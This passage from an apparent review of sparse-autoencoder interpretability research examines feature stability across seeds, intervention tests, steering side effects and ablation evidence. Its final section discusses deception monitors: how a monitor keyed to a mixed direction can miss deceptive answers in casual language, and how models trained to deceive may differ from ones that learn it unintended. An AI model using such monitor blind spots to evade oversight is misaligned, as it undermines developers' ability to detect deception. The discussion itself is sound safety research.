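The TopK row for Pythia shows that the problem described by the theorem occurs in practice. A dictionary similarity of 0.813, close to the value that Song and colleagues considered high, went with an overlap of 0.398. On a typical input, only about 23 of the 40 active features in one run were active in the other. An explanation of a sentence based on one run would therefore include about 17 features missing from an explanation based on the other.

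On synthetic data, the multistep encoder made the runs almost identical. To see what the one-step encoder was missing, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that picks atoms one at a time. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good enough and the encoder was limiting the overlap. TopK also did poorly because the planted features could have negative strengths. An SAE with only positive codes needed two opposite atoms for each of the 4,096 features, and it had room for only half that many atoms.

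The success did not carry over to Pythia, where the multistep variant had the best reconstruction but a lower overlap than plain TopK. AbsTopK, which has neither the penalty nor the new encoder, had the highest overlap. The penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526, but raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the multistep variant fails because training does not find the best solution. On real activations, matching pursuit also agreed less between runs than the SAEs' own encoders did, the reverse of the result on synthetic data.

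Standard benchmarks would not have revealed these differences in overlap. On Pythia, the four variants' overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631, but their sparse probing accuracies were all between 0.906 and 0.909.

### More data and the same benchmark scores

In Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the same gap appears when the amount of training data changes. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they found:

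| SAE type | Activations | Same partner in both pairings | Also above 0.7 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Meanwhile, many benchmark scores barely changed. One ReLU SAE preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. Its explanation score went from 0.70 to 0.71, though its single-code probing accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Other scores went up in some configurations and down in others. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have stopped while the dictionary's individual features were still changing.

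The partner column shows that two atoms can be each other's best available match without having the same meaning. One pair with low similarity matched a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting and code. Another, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matched medical vocabulary with mathematical expressions. Only the pair above 0.8 had the same meaning in both runs, representing comparative words such as those followed by "than".

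Two details of the experiment limit what it shows about data. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, for example 2782. With thousands of atoms, this would almost never happen if the runs had started from independent weights, so they probably shared their initial weights. The high rate of common partners may then reflect atoms that stayed close to their initial values. Ghosh and colleagues also state that they fixed the number of training steps and that they used each activation once. These statements seem to conflict, because at the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The effect of less data is therefore hard to separate from that of shorter training.

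Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on a fraction of the data and on all of it converge as the data grow. But the proof assumes that the best solution is unique and that training finds it, which are the two points in dispute.

### What agreement proves

If runs disagree, the data and the method, including its imperfect training, do not determine a single answer. By the bound given earlier, the runs also cannot all be close to the true factors.

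That holds for a dictionary as a whole, but not for the individual features in it. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The best-matching atoms had a similarity of 0.95 to the planted features, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Every run had found the planted features, but the surplus atoms differed from run to run. Low average agreement therefore doesn't show that a feature found in every run is wrong.

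Agreement between runs does rule out some illusions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanation scores were still high, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A readable description of a feature therefore doesn't indicate that a second run would find it again.

However, SAE runs can all agree on a wrong answer, as with PCA earlier, because they share the same data, architecture and preference for sparse codes. Suppose that in a collection of texts, every French text is about tennis and every text about tennis is in French. Let a_F and a_T be perpendicular directions of length one for the two factors, and let both be present with the same strength s. The activation contains

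s a_F + s a_T = (√2 s) u, with u = (a_F + a_T)/√2.

An SAE can describe this with two atoms, whose codes add up to 2s, or with the single atom u and a code of 1.41s. The reconstruction is the same, but the merged atom needs only one active code and has a smaller penalty, so either kind of sparsity favors it. If training succeeds, every seed produces u. The runs then agree perfectly on the atom, when it is active and how strongly, although u has a similarity of only 0.71 with each of the true directions.

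The error appears when one factor occurs without the other. For example, a French recipe produces the activation s a_F. An encoder that reads along u gives it a code of 0.71s, half the usual value, which would still trigger a tennis alarm with a low threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states the general rule that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

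Theorem 3.6 does not rule this out. Its requirement that no two atoms always occur together applies to the atoms the SAE has learned, and u is a single atom that can occur in many combinations with others. More seeds or more text from the same source would only add to the false confidence. Changing the data to break the link helps, for example by adding French recipes and English reports on tennis. If u then splits into two atoms, it was a mixture. But the evaluator has to suspect the link first, and a large collection of text may contain many links that nobody has noticed.

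### Unstable features as parts of a larger set

A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real. Paulo and Belrose found many such features with good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. By their figures, nine runs contain about 100,000 features that occur in only one run, three times as many as one of their dictionaries can hold. Each run may therefore be a different selection from a larger set of valid features.

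Gerasimov and colleagues propose another explanation, in which the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Suppose a model represents compass directions as points on a circle. The model does use the plane of the circle, but no pair of axes in it is special, so one run may choose north and east while another chooses north-east and south-east. The researchers tested the idea by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The runs recovered the 80 features nearly every time, but recovered those in the plane about a quarter of the time and got their directions wrong more often.

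This would resolve much of the dispute. Paulo and Belrose would be right that individual atoms vary between runs, and Song and colleagues would be right that the runs have learned something in common. The equivalence class would have to allow any change of axes within a shared subspace, not just reordering and rescaling.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the synthetic result. The unstable atoms occupied a space of roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768. A random subspace of that size contains about 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The leading directions of one run's unstable atoms also accounted well for those of other runs, which is more telling than the overlap alone. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

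They also found that unstable features matter less to the model. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction did little damage, even when they removed four times as many as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower frequency. Parts of words were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. They then pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief retraining, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

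Keeping only stable features may therefore be reasonable for describing a model in general, but it is risky for monitoring, which may depend on rare features, the ones most likely to differ between runs. Evaluators who find such a feature in only one run can look for it in others, both as a single atom and as a combination of several. They can also compare the candidates' effects instead of their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output when removed, alongside how many have similar directions.

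## Testing features by intervention and by use

Most of the tests so far examine what a representation contains, not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change a feature while the model is running and observe the output. If the output changes as expected from the feature's label, and similar changes to other features don't have the same effect, the model uses the feature.

A model can use a feature that is not one of the factors that generated its data. The network that warns when a disc comes close to the edge of a picture computes the distance to the nearest edge. Raising that feature turns the warning off, so the network uses it, but the factors that generated the pictures were position and brightness. The same network might also encode brightness, a real factor, perfectly but ignore it. Changing the brightness feature would then not affect the warning.

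Three kinds of intervention are common. Let d be an atom of length one and c its code for an activation a. Ablation removes the feature, giving a − cd. Steering adds a chosen amount of it, giving a + λd. An interchange replaces c with c′, the feature's value on a different input, giving a + (c′ − c)d. An interchange keeps the feature within its normal range, while steering with a large λ can create activations that never otherwise occur in the model.

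A good intervention test checks what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed. Suppose an SAE has merged French and tennis into one atom because the two always occurred together in its training text. Adding this atom while the model continues an English recipe pushes the output towards both French and tennis. Someone who checks only the language will record a success and miss the shift towards tennis.

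### Changing one fact about Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for language models. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A method proposes a feature for one attribute, and the test measures whether an interchange changes that attribute and no other.

Suppose that someone has proposed a feature for the country of a city. The model reads a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and h is its activation at the last token of "Paris". It also reads "Tokyo is a large city", which gives an activation h′ at the end of "Tokyo". The feature may be a subspace with several dimensions, so let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span it. The interchange replaces h with

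h* = h + QQᵀ(h′ − h).

This replaces the part of the Paris activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part of the Tokyo activation and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h = (3, 1), h′ = (−2, 5) and the feature lies along the first coordinate, then h* = (−2, 1). The model then finishes the prompt from h*. If it outputs "Japan" instead of "France", the feature has passed the first half of the test.

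For the second half, the researcher gives the model "People in Paris speak" and makes the same interchange. The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the supposed country feature also carries information about language.

The cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute takes the second city's value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. This averaging can obscure a failure on one attribute. If the country changes in 80% of trials, the language survives in 40%, and the other four attributes survive in 60, 70, 80 and 90%, isolation is 68% and the overall score is 74%, even though the language changes in most trials.

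Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. They measured the scores on cities and other entities held back from training, and separately on new wordings of the prompts:

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
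| Multi-task alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the subspace whose interchange best produces the desired answer. The multi-task version also penalises changes to the other attributes during training. Both methods had the advantage of training on interchanges like those in the test, while the SAE was trained without labels and a probe served only to choose its codes.

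If the model answered every unedited prompt correctly, an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because its cause score would be near zero and its isolation perfect. By that standard, the SAE did no better than leaving the activation alone. Reconstruction error may explain part of its low score, since the SAE rebuilt the whole activation and not just the feature. A passing score would also be weak evidence about the SAE's directions, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with soft-frozen atoms did as well as fully trained ones on this kind of editing.

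Even the best method could not separate country from language, the pair in the example. All five supervised methods had difficulty with this pair and with latitude and longitude, although language and continent could be separated. One explanation is that nobody has found the right subspace yet. Another is that the model computes the language from the country in its later layers. In that case even a perfect country feature would fail the isolation test, because changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable and treat such failures as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. Researchers should therefore run a further experiment before rejecting a feature with a low isolation score.

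### Separate codes with shared effects

Researchers often hope that if each code follows one concept, they can also change each concept on its own. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

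The codes looked well separated on the label-based scores. DCI disentanglement was high, meaning that most codes predicted only one concept, but completeness was low because a concept was usually spread over about ten codes. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single code might affect its own concept too little but would not affect the others.

For each concept value, such as "science", they took the code with the highest correlation and set it to five times its largest value in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that only the steering could change the model's behaviour. They then used probes on the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j after steering the code for value i, the selectivity of that code is

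|Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the values of the other three concepts. Independence is the corresponding ratio for a concept, and compares the effect of its own code with the effects of the codes for other concepts. When the concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data, the averages were:

| SAE type | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
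|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Steering raised the intended concept but also moved many others. The selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of seven to nine side effects, so measuring more concepts would lower the score even if no single side effect grew. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect, or an average of roughly 0.4 times each. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, the typical side effect was only about 0.15 times the intended one.

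Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the features interfere with one another by steering two codes at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. However, effects can add in this way even when the codes are not selective. For example, if one code raises the log-odds of French by 2 and of tennis by 1, and a second code raises them by 1 and 2, steering both raises each by 3, as addition predicts, although each code changes both concepts. R² is also a lenient measure here because the team varied the steering strength from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and the largest effects dominate the calculation.

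The label-based scores depend only on the encoder, while steering uses the atoms, which is probably why the scores failed to predict these results. Mueller and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues, who earlier reported that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

The selectivity measurement has two weaknesses. At five times a code's normal maximum, some side effects may come from the size of the intervention rather than the direction of the atom. The probes also only estimate what the model is about to write, and Mueller and colleagues did not check the side effects in generated text.

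### What happens when a feature is missing

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the simplest features they could find, those that respond to a single word and its variants. The meaning of such a feature is hardly in doubt, and removing it should make the model less likely to produce that word.

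In seven combinations of model and SAE, covering 208 layers, they removed each single-word feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in the word's logit. For comparison, they removed random features of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the random features did.

That count concerns layers, and most individual effects were small. About half of the features were for nouns with ordinary content, and their average effect on the word's logit was −0.063. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had an average effect of −0.522, which cuts the odds by about 40%. Calling most of these features "necessary" overstates the result, since the model could still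 produce the word without them.

How Cho and colleagues chose features could explain part of the effect. They selected atoms that resemble the word's own embedding, and removing such a direction may lower the word's logit whatever role the direction plays. When they used controls that resembled an embedding equally well, the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases.

Other features could substitute for some of the ablated ones. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues converted the activation at that layer directly into a ranking of words and checked whether the target word had stayed within twice its original rank. The word stayed within that limit for 96 to 98% of the features from LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, but for only 62 to 71% of those from the GemmaScope collection in two of its three models. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained.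 But they applied LlamaScope only to Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and GemmaScope only to Gemma models, so the models themselves could also explain the difference.

Their comparison within the Gemma models avoids this problem. For 627 words that had a feature in both GemmaScope and a set of BatchTopK SAEs, removing the BatchTopK feature tended to do more damage than removing the GemmaScope one, although the difference in the word's final rank was small. So the effect of removing "the feature for a word" depends partly on which SAE the feature comes from.

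An ablation that has no effect also doesn't prove that a feature is unused, because another feature may substitute for it. Suppose a model answers in French if either of two directions is active, and both are active on French prompts. Removing one has no effect because the other is enough, so an evaluator who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but the evaluator has to know which features to remove together.

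### Several explanations for the same interventions

A feature usually comes with an explanation of how the model uses it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation can pass intervention tests. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

Their main example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it. One checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and outputs 1 if either holds. The other checks for "A or B" and for "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first holds and the second does not.

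A network built by hand shows how both accounts can pass. Write [x]₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

v = [A − B]₊, w = [B − A]₊, t = [A + B − 1]₊.

The second layer computes r = v + w + t and copies t, and the output is 1 if r minus the copy of t exceeds ½. The four possible inputs give:

| A, B | v | w | t | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
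| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first layer, v matches "A without B" and w matches "B without A". If we run the network on the input (1, 1) but take v from the input (1, 0), then v = 1 and t = 1, so r = 2 and the output is 1, as the first account predicts. In the second layer, r matches "A or B" and the copy of t matches "A and B". If we run the network on (1, 1) but take r from (0, 0), the difference is −1 and the output is 0, as the second account predicts. Every other interchange also gives the predicted output, so each account gets a perfect score.

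Méloux and colleagues treat the two accounts as incompatible because they name different algorithms for the same behaviour, though one could reply that each is correct for its own layer. Their other results are harder to dismiss. In a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many subnetworks that computed the function perfectly on their own, several consistent interpretations of the same subnetwork, and several places where the same algorithm fitted equally well.

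Successful interventions therefore rule out explanations that predict the wrong output, but not all competing ones. Larger networks probably allow more competing explanations, and nobody can list them all. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only for one that lets them predict and control the model. Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

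### Alignments that are too flexible

The test on Paris looked for the country in a fixed subspace. Some features may have a more complicated form. For example, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange tests, allows for such features by letting any invertible function φ translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. The test then interchanges the translated coordinates and uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation.

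Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some φ gives a perfect score.

The test on Paris shows why. Suppose every prompt produces a different activation in the chosen layer. Then φ can be a lookup table that maps each activation to a pair: the country of the city in the prompt and a label for the prompt. Putting Tokyo's country into the prompt about the country of Paris gives the pair (Japan, Paris country prompt). No real prompt has this pair, so the researcher can make φ⁻¹ map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the remaining layers output "Japan". The researcher can also map (Japan, Paris language prompt) to an unused activation that makes those layers output "French". The feature now passes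 both halves of the test, even if the network has no separate representation of countries.

The theorem assumes that different inputs have different activations, so that the lookup works. It also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer, so that φ⁻¹ always has a suitable activation to return. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and that the network solves the task without intervention. The proof constructs φ one layer at a time and stores a copy of the earlier variables in coordinates that the interchange doesn't change.

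This trick doesn't work with a fixed subspace, because the formula for h* is the same for every prompt. But the theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training can find one. Their language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

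With a flexible φ, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size perfectly. It could also be aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible φ scored almost perfectly from the start. Scores from linear maps followed the model's performance more closely but were sometimes higher, so even a linear map can supply part of the solution.

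Flexibility can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons easily in the early layers but much less easily in the third. With a flexible φ, all layers scored nearly the same.

The flexible maps did fail one test, scoring low when the training and test sentences used different names. Holding out whole entities for testing, as RAVEL does, is therefore an important safeguard, and a randomly initialised model makes a good control. Neither removes the dilemma in the paper's title. A linear map may miss a feature the model uses, while a flexible one may create a feature the model lacks, and there is no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow.

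### Matching claims to evidence

Many disputes about features arise because the evidence answers a weaker question than the claim does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts questions with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The paper's main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

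| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal can be read from this layer | A probe that predicts refusals on labelled prompts | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Changing this direction changes how often the model refuses | An intervention on a set of prompts, compared with the unedited model | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
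| On this prompt, a certain change would have made the model refuse | A comparison for the same prompt, with and without the change | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

The paper applies the same reasoning to common methods. SAE training supports the claim that a dictionary reconstructs the activations sparsely, but not that its atoms are the model's unique set of concepts. A good explanation score shows that a description predicts when a code is active, which is an association. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit matters on the tested prompts, but other circuits may explain the behaviour equally well.

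In the simplest case, a researcher can test a counterfactual claim by running a deterministic network again on the same prompt with a specified change to its activations. The paper describes counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic for this case. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To check the claim that "the model would have refused if the request had sounded less polite", someone has to know which change to the activations corresponds only to politeness, which is the identifiability problem again.

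None of the three rungs, applied to the model's activations, shows that a feature corresponds to something outside the model. Researchers have to intervene on the model to show that a "refusal" direction controls refusals. To show that a "French" direction tracks the language of a text, they also need texts in which the language varies independently of topic, length and anything else that usually correlates with it.

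### A practical test on cell images

Usefulness can also count as evidence. If a method is supposed to separate the factors, its codes should help with a task where separation matters. Nelson and colleagues tried this on microscope images of cells in their work on statistical and structural identifiability.

Biologists alter a gene in some cells, leave others unaltered as controls, then stain and photograph them all to look for differences. The images also vary for technical reasons, such as which plate held the cells and which microscope or laboratory produced the images. These batch effects can be mistaken for biological differences. A classifier that learns to recognise altered cells on some plates may do worse on others because it has relied on features of the plates. If the codes kept biological and technical factors apart, a classifier could use only the biological ones.

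Nelson and colleagues ran the images through OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder that other researchers had trained on such data. They compared four versions of its representation: the raw codes, whitened codes, whitened codes rotated by ICA, and whitened codes rotated at random. Whitening rotates the codes to their principal components and rescales each component. For each version, they trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from controls on some plates and tested it on others.

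The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random control. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages were:

| Gene | Raw | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
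| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The random rotation makes this a well-designed comparison because it neither adds nor removes information, so the last two columns differ only in the choice of axes. The axes matter because the classifier consists of decision trees, which split the data on one code at a time. A single split can capture much of a gene's effect if the effect lies along one code, but a tree needs many small splits to approximate an effect that lies along the diagonal between two codes. Rescaling a single code makes almost no difference to a tree, so the gain from whitening must also come mainly from its change of axes.

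For CYP11B1, ICA scored 0.031 higher than the random rotation and 0.017 higher than whitening alone. These gaps are about 2.8 and 1.8 times their uncertainty, calculated from the reported standard errors as if the scores were independent. The scores are not quite independent, because every version used the same plates. ICA scored highest for all six genes, but these are not six separate confirmations, because the experiments shared the same 22,062 controls.

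The result shows only that ICA found axes along which a decision tree can use the biological signal more easily, and that this advantage carried over to plates the classifier had not seen. The classifier also relied on fewer codes after ICA. Nelson and colleagues compared the most important quarter of the codes with the rest. The top quarter's advantage in AUROC was 16% for the raw representation, 29% after the random rotation and 39% after ICA, so more than half of the increase from 16% to 39% did not depend on ICA.

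Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA separates biological variation from batch effects, but they don't report testing the codes for batch effects. They could have trained a classifier to predict the plate from the codes. If ICA separates the two kinds of variation, the codes that predict the plate should differ from those that predict the altered gene. Without this test, we can't rule out that each useful code carries information about both. ICA may have helped only because it favours codes with strongly non-normal distributions, which could suit decision trees whether or not the codes match real factors.

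Repeating the procedure on a second, separately trained microscopy model would strengthen the case if the same codes returned. Holding out whole laboratories or microscopes would test for batch effects shared by plates from the same source. The split between training and test plates also needs clarifying. According to the main text, each classifier was trained on 80% of the plates and tested on the other 20%, but the appendix describes training on a single plate and testing on all the others. The second task is much harder, so an AUROC of 0.709 would be a stronger result if the paper used that split.

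### Judging tools by their use in safety work

The microscopy case had a clear measure of success. Researchers can judge AI safety tools the same way, by how well they do a job such as detecting deceptive answers.

*Causality is Key* discusses this general approach, called pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by measurable results rather than by how well it explains the model. The paper treats causal analysis as a complement, because a good result on one set of cases does not show when the method will work on others.

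A monitor can be useful without identifying any factor correctly. Suppose its alarm depends on a direction that mixes deception with formal language. The alarm will catch most deceptive answers as long as most of them are formal, but it will miss a deceptive answer in casual language. Success in use therefore shows that the monitor predicts misbehaviour under the conditions in which people have used it, but not that the direction represents deception itself.

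Even the predictive claim is hard to check from use alone. Suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations and investigators find real misbehaviour in 90. They know that 90% of the alarms were justified, but they don't know whether the monitor missed 10 other cases or 10,000. A second monitor that reads only the model's visible output is a useful control. If it catches the same cases, reading the internal activity has added nothing. Researchers can also remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model answers honestly.

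Developers can estimate how many cases a monitor misses by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor flags it. This method has the same weakness as planting known features in artificial data. It tests only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant, and a model that learned to deceive without its developers intending it may represent deception differently from one they trained to deceive.
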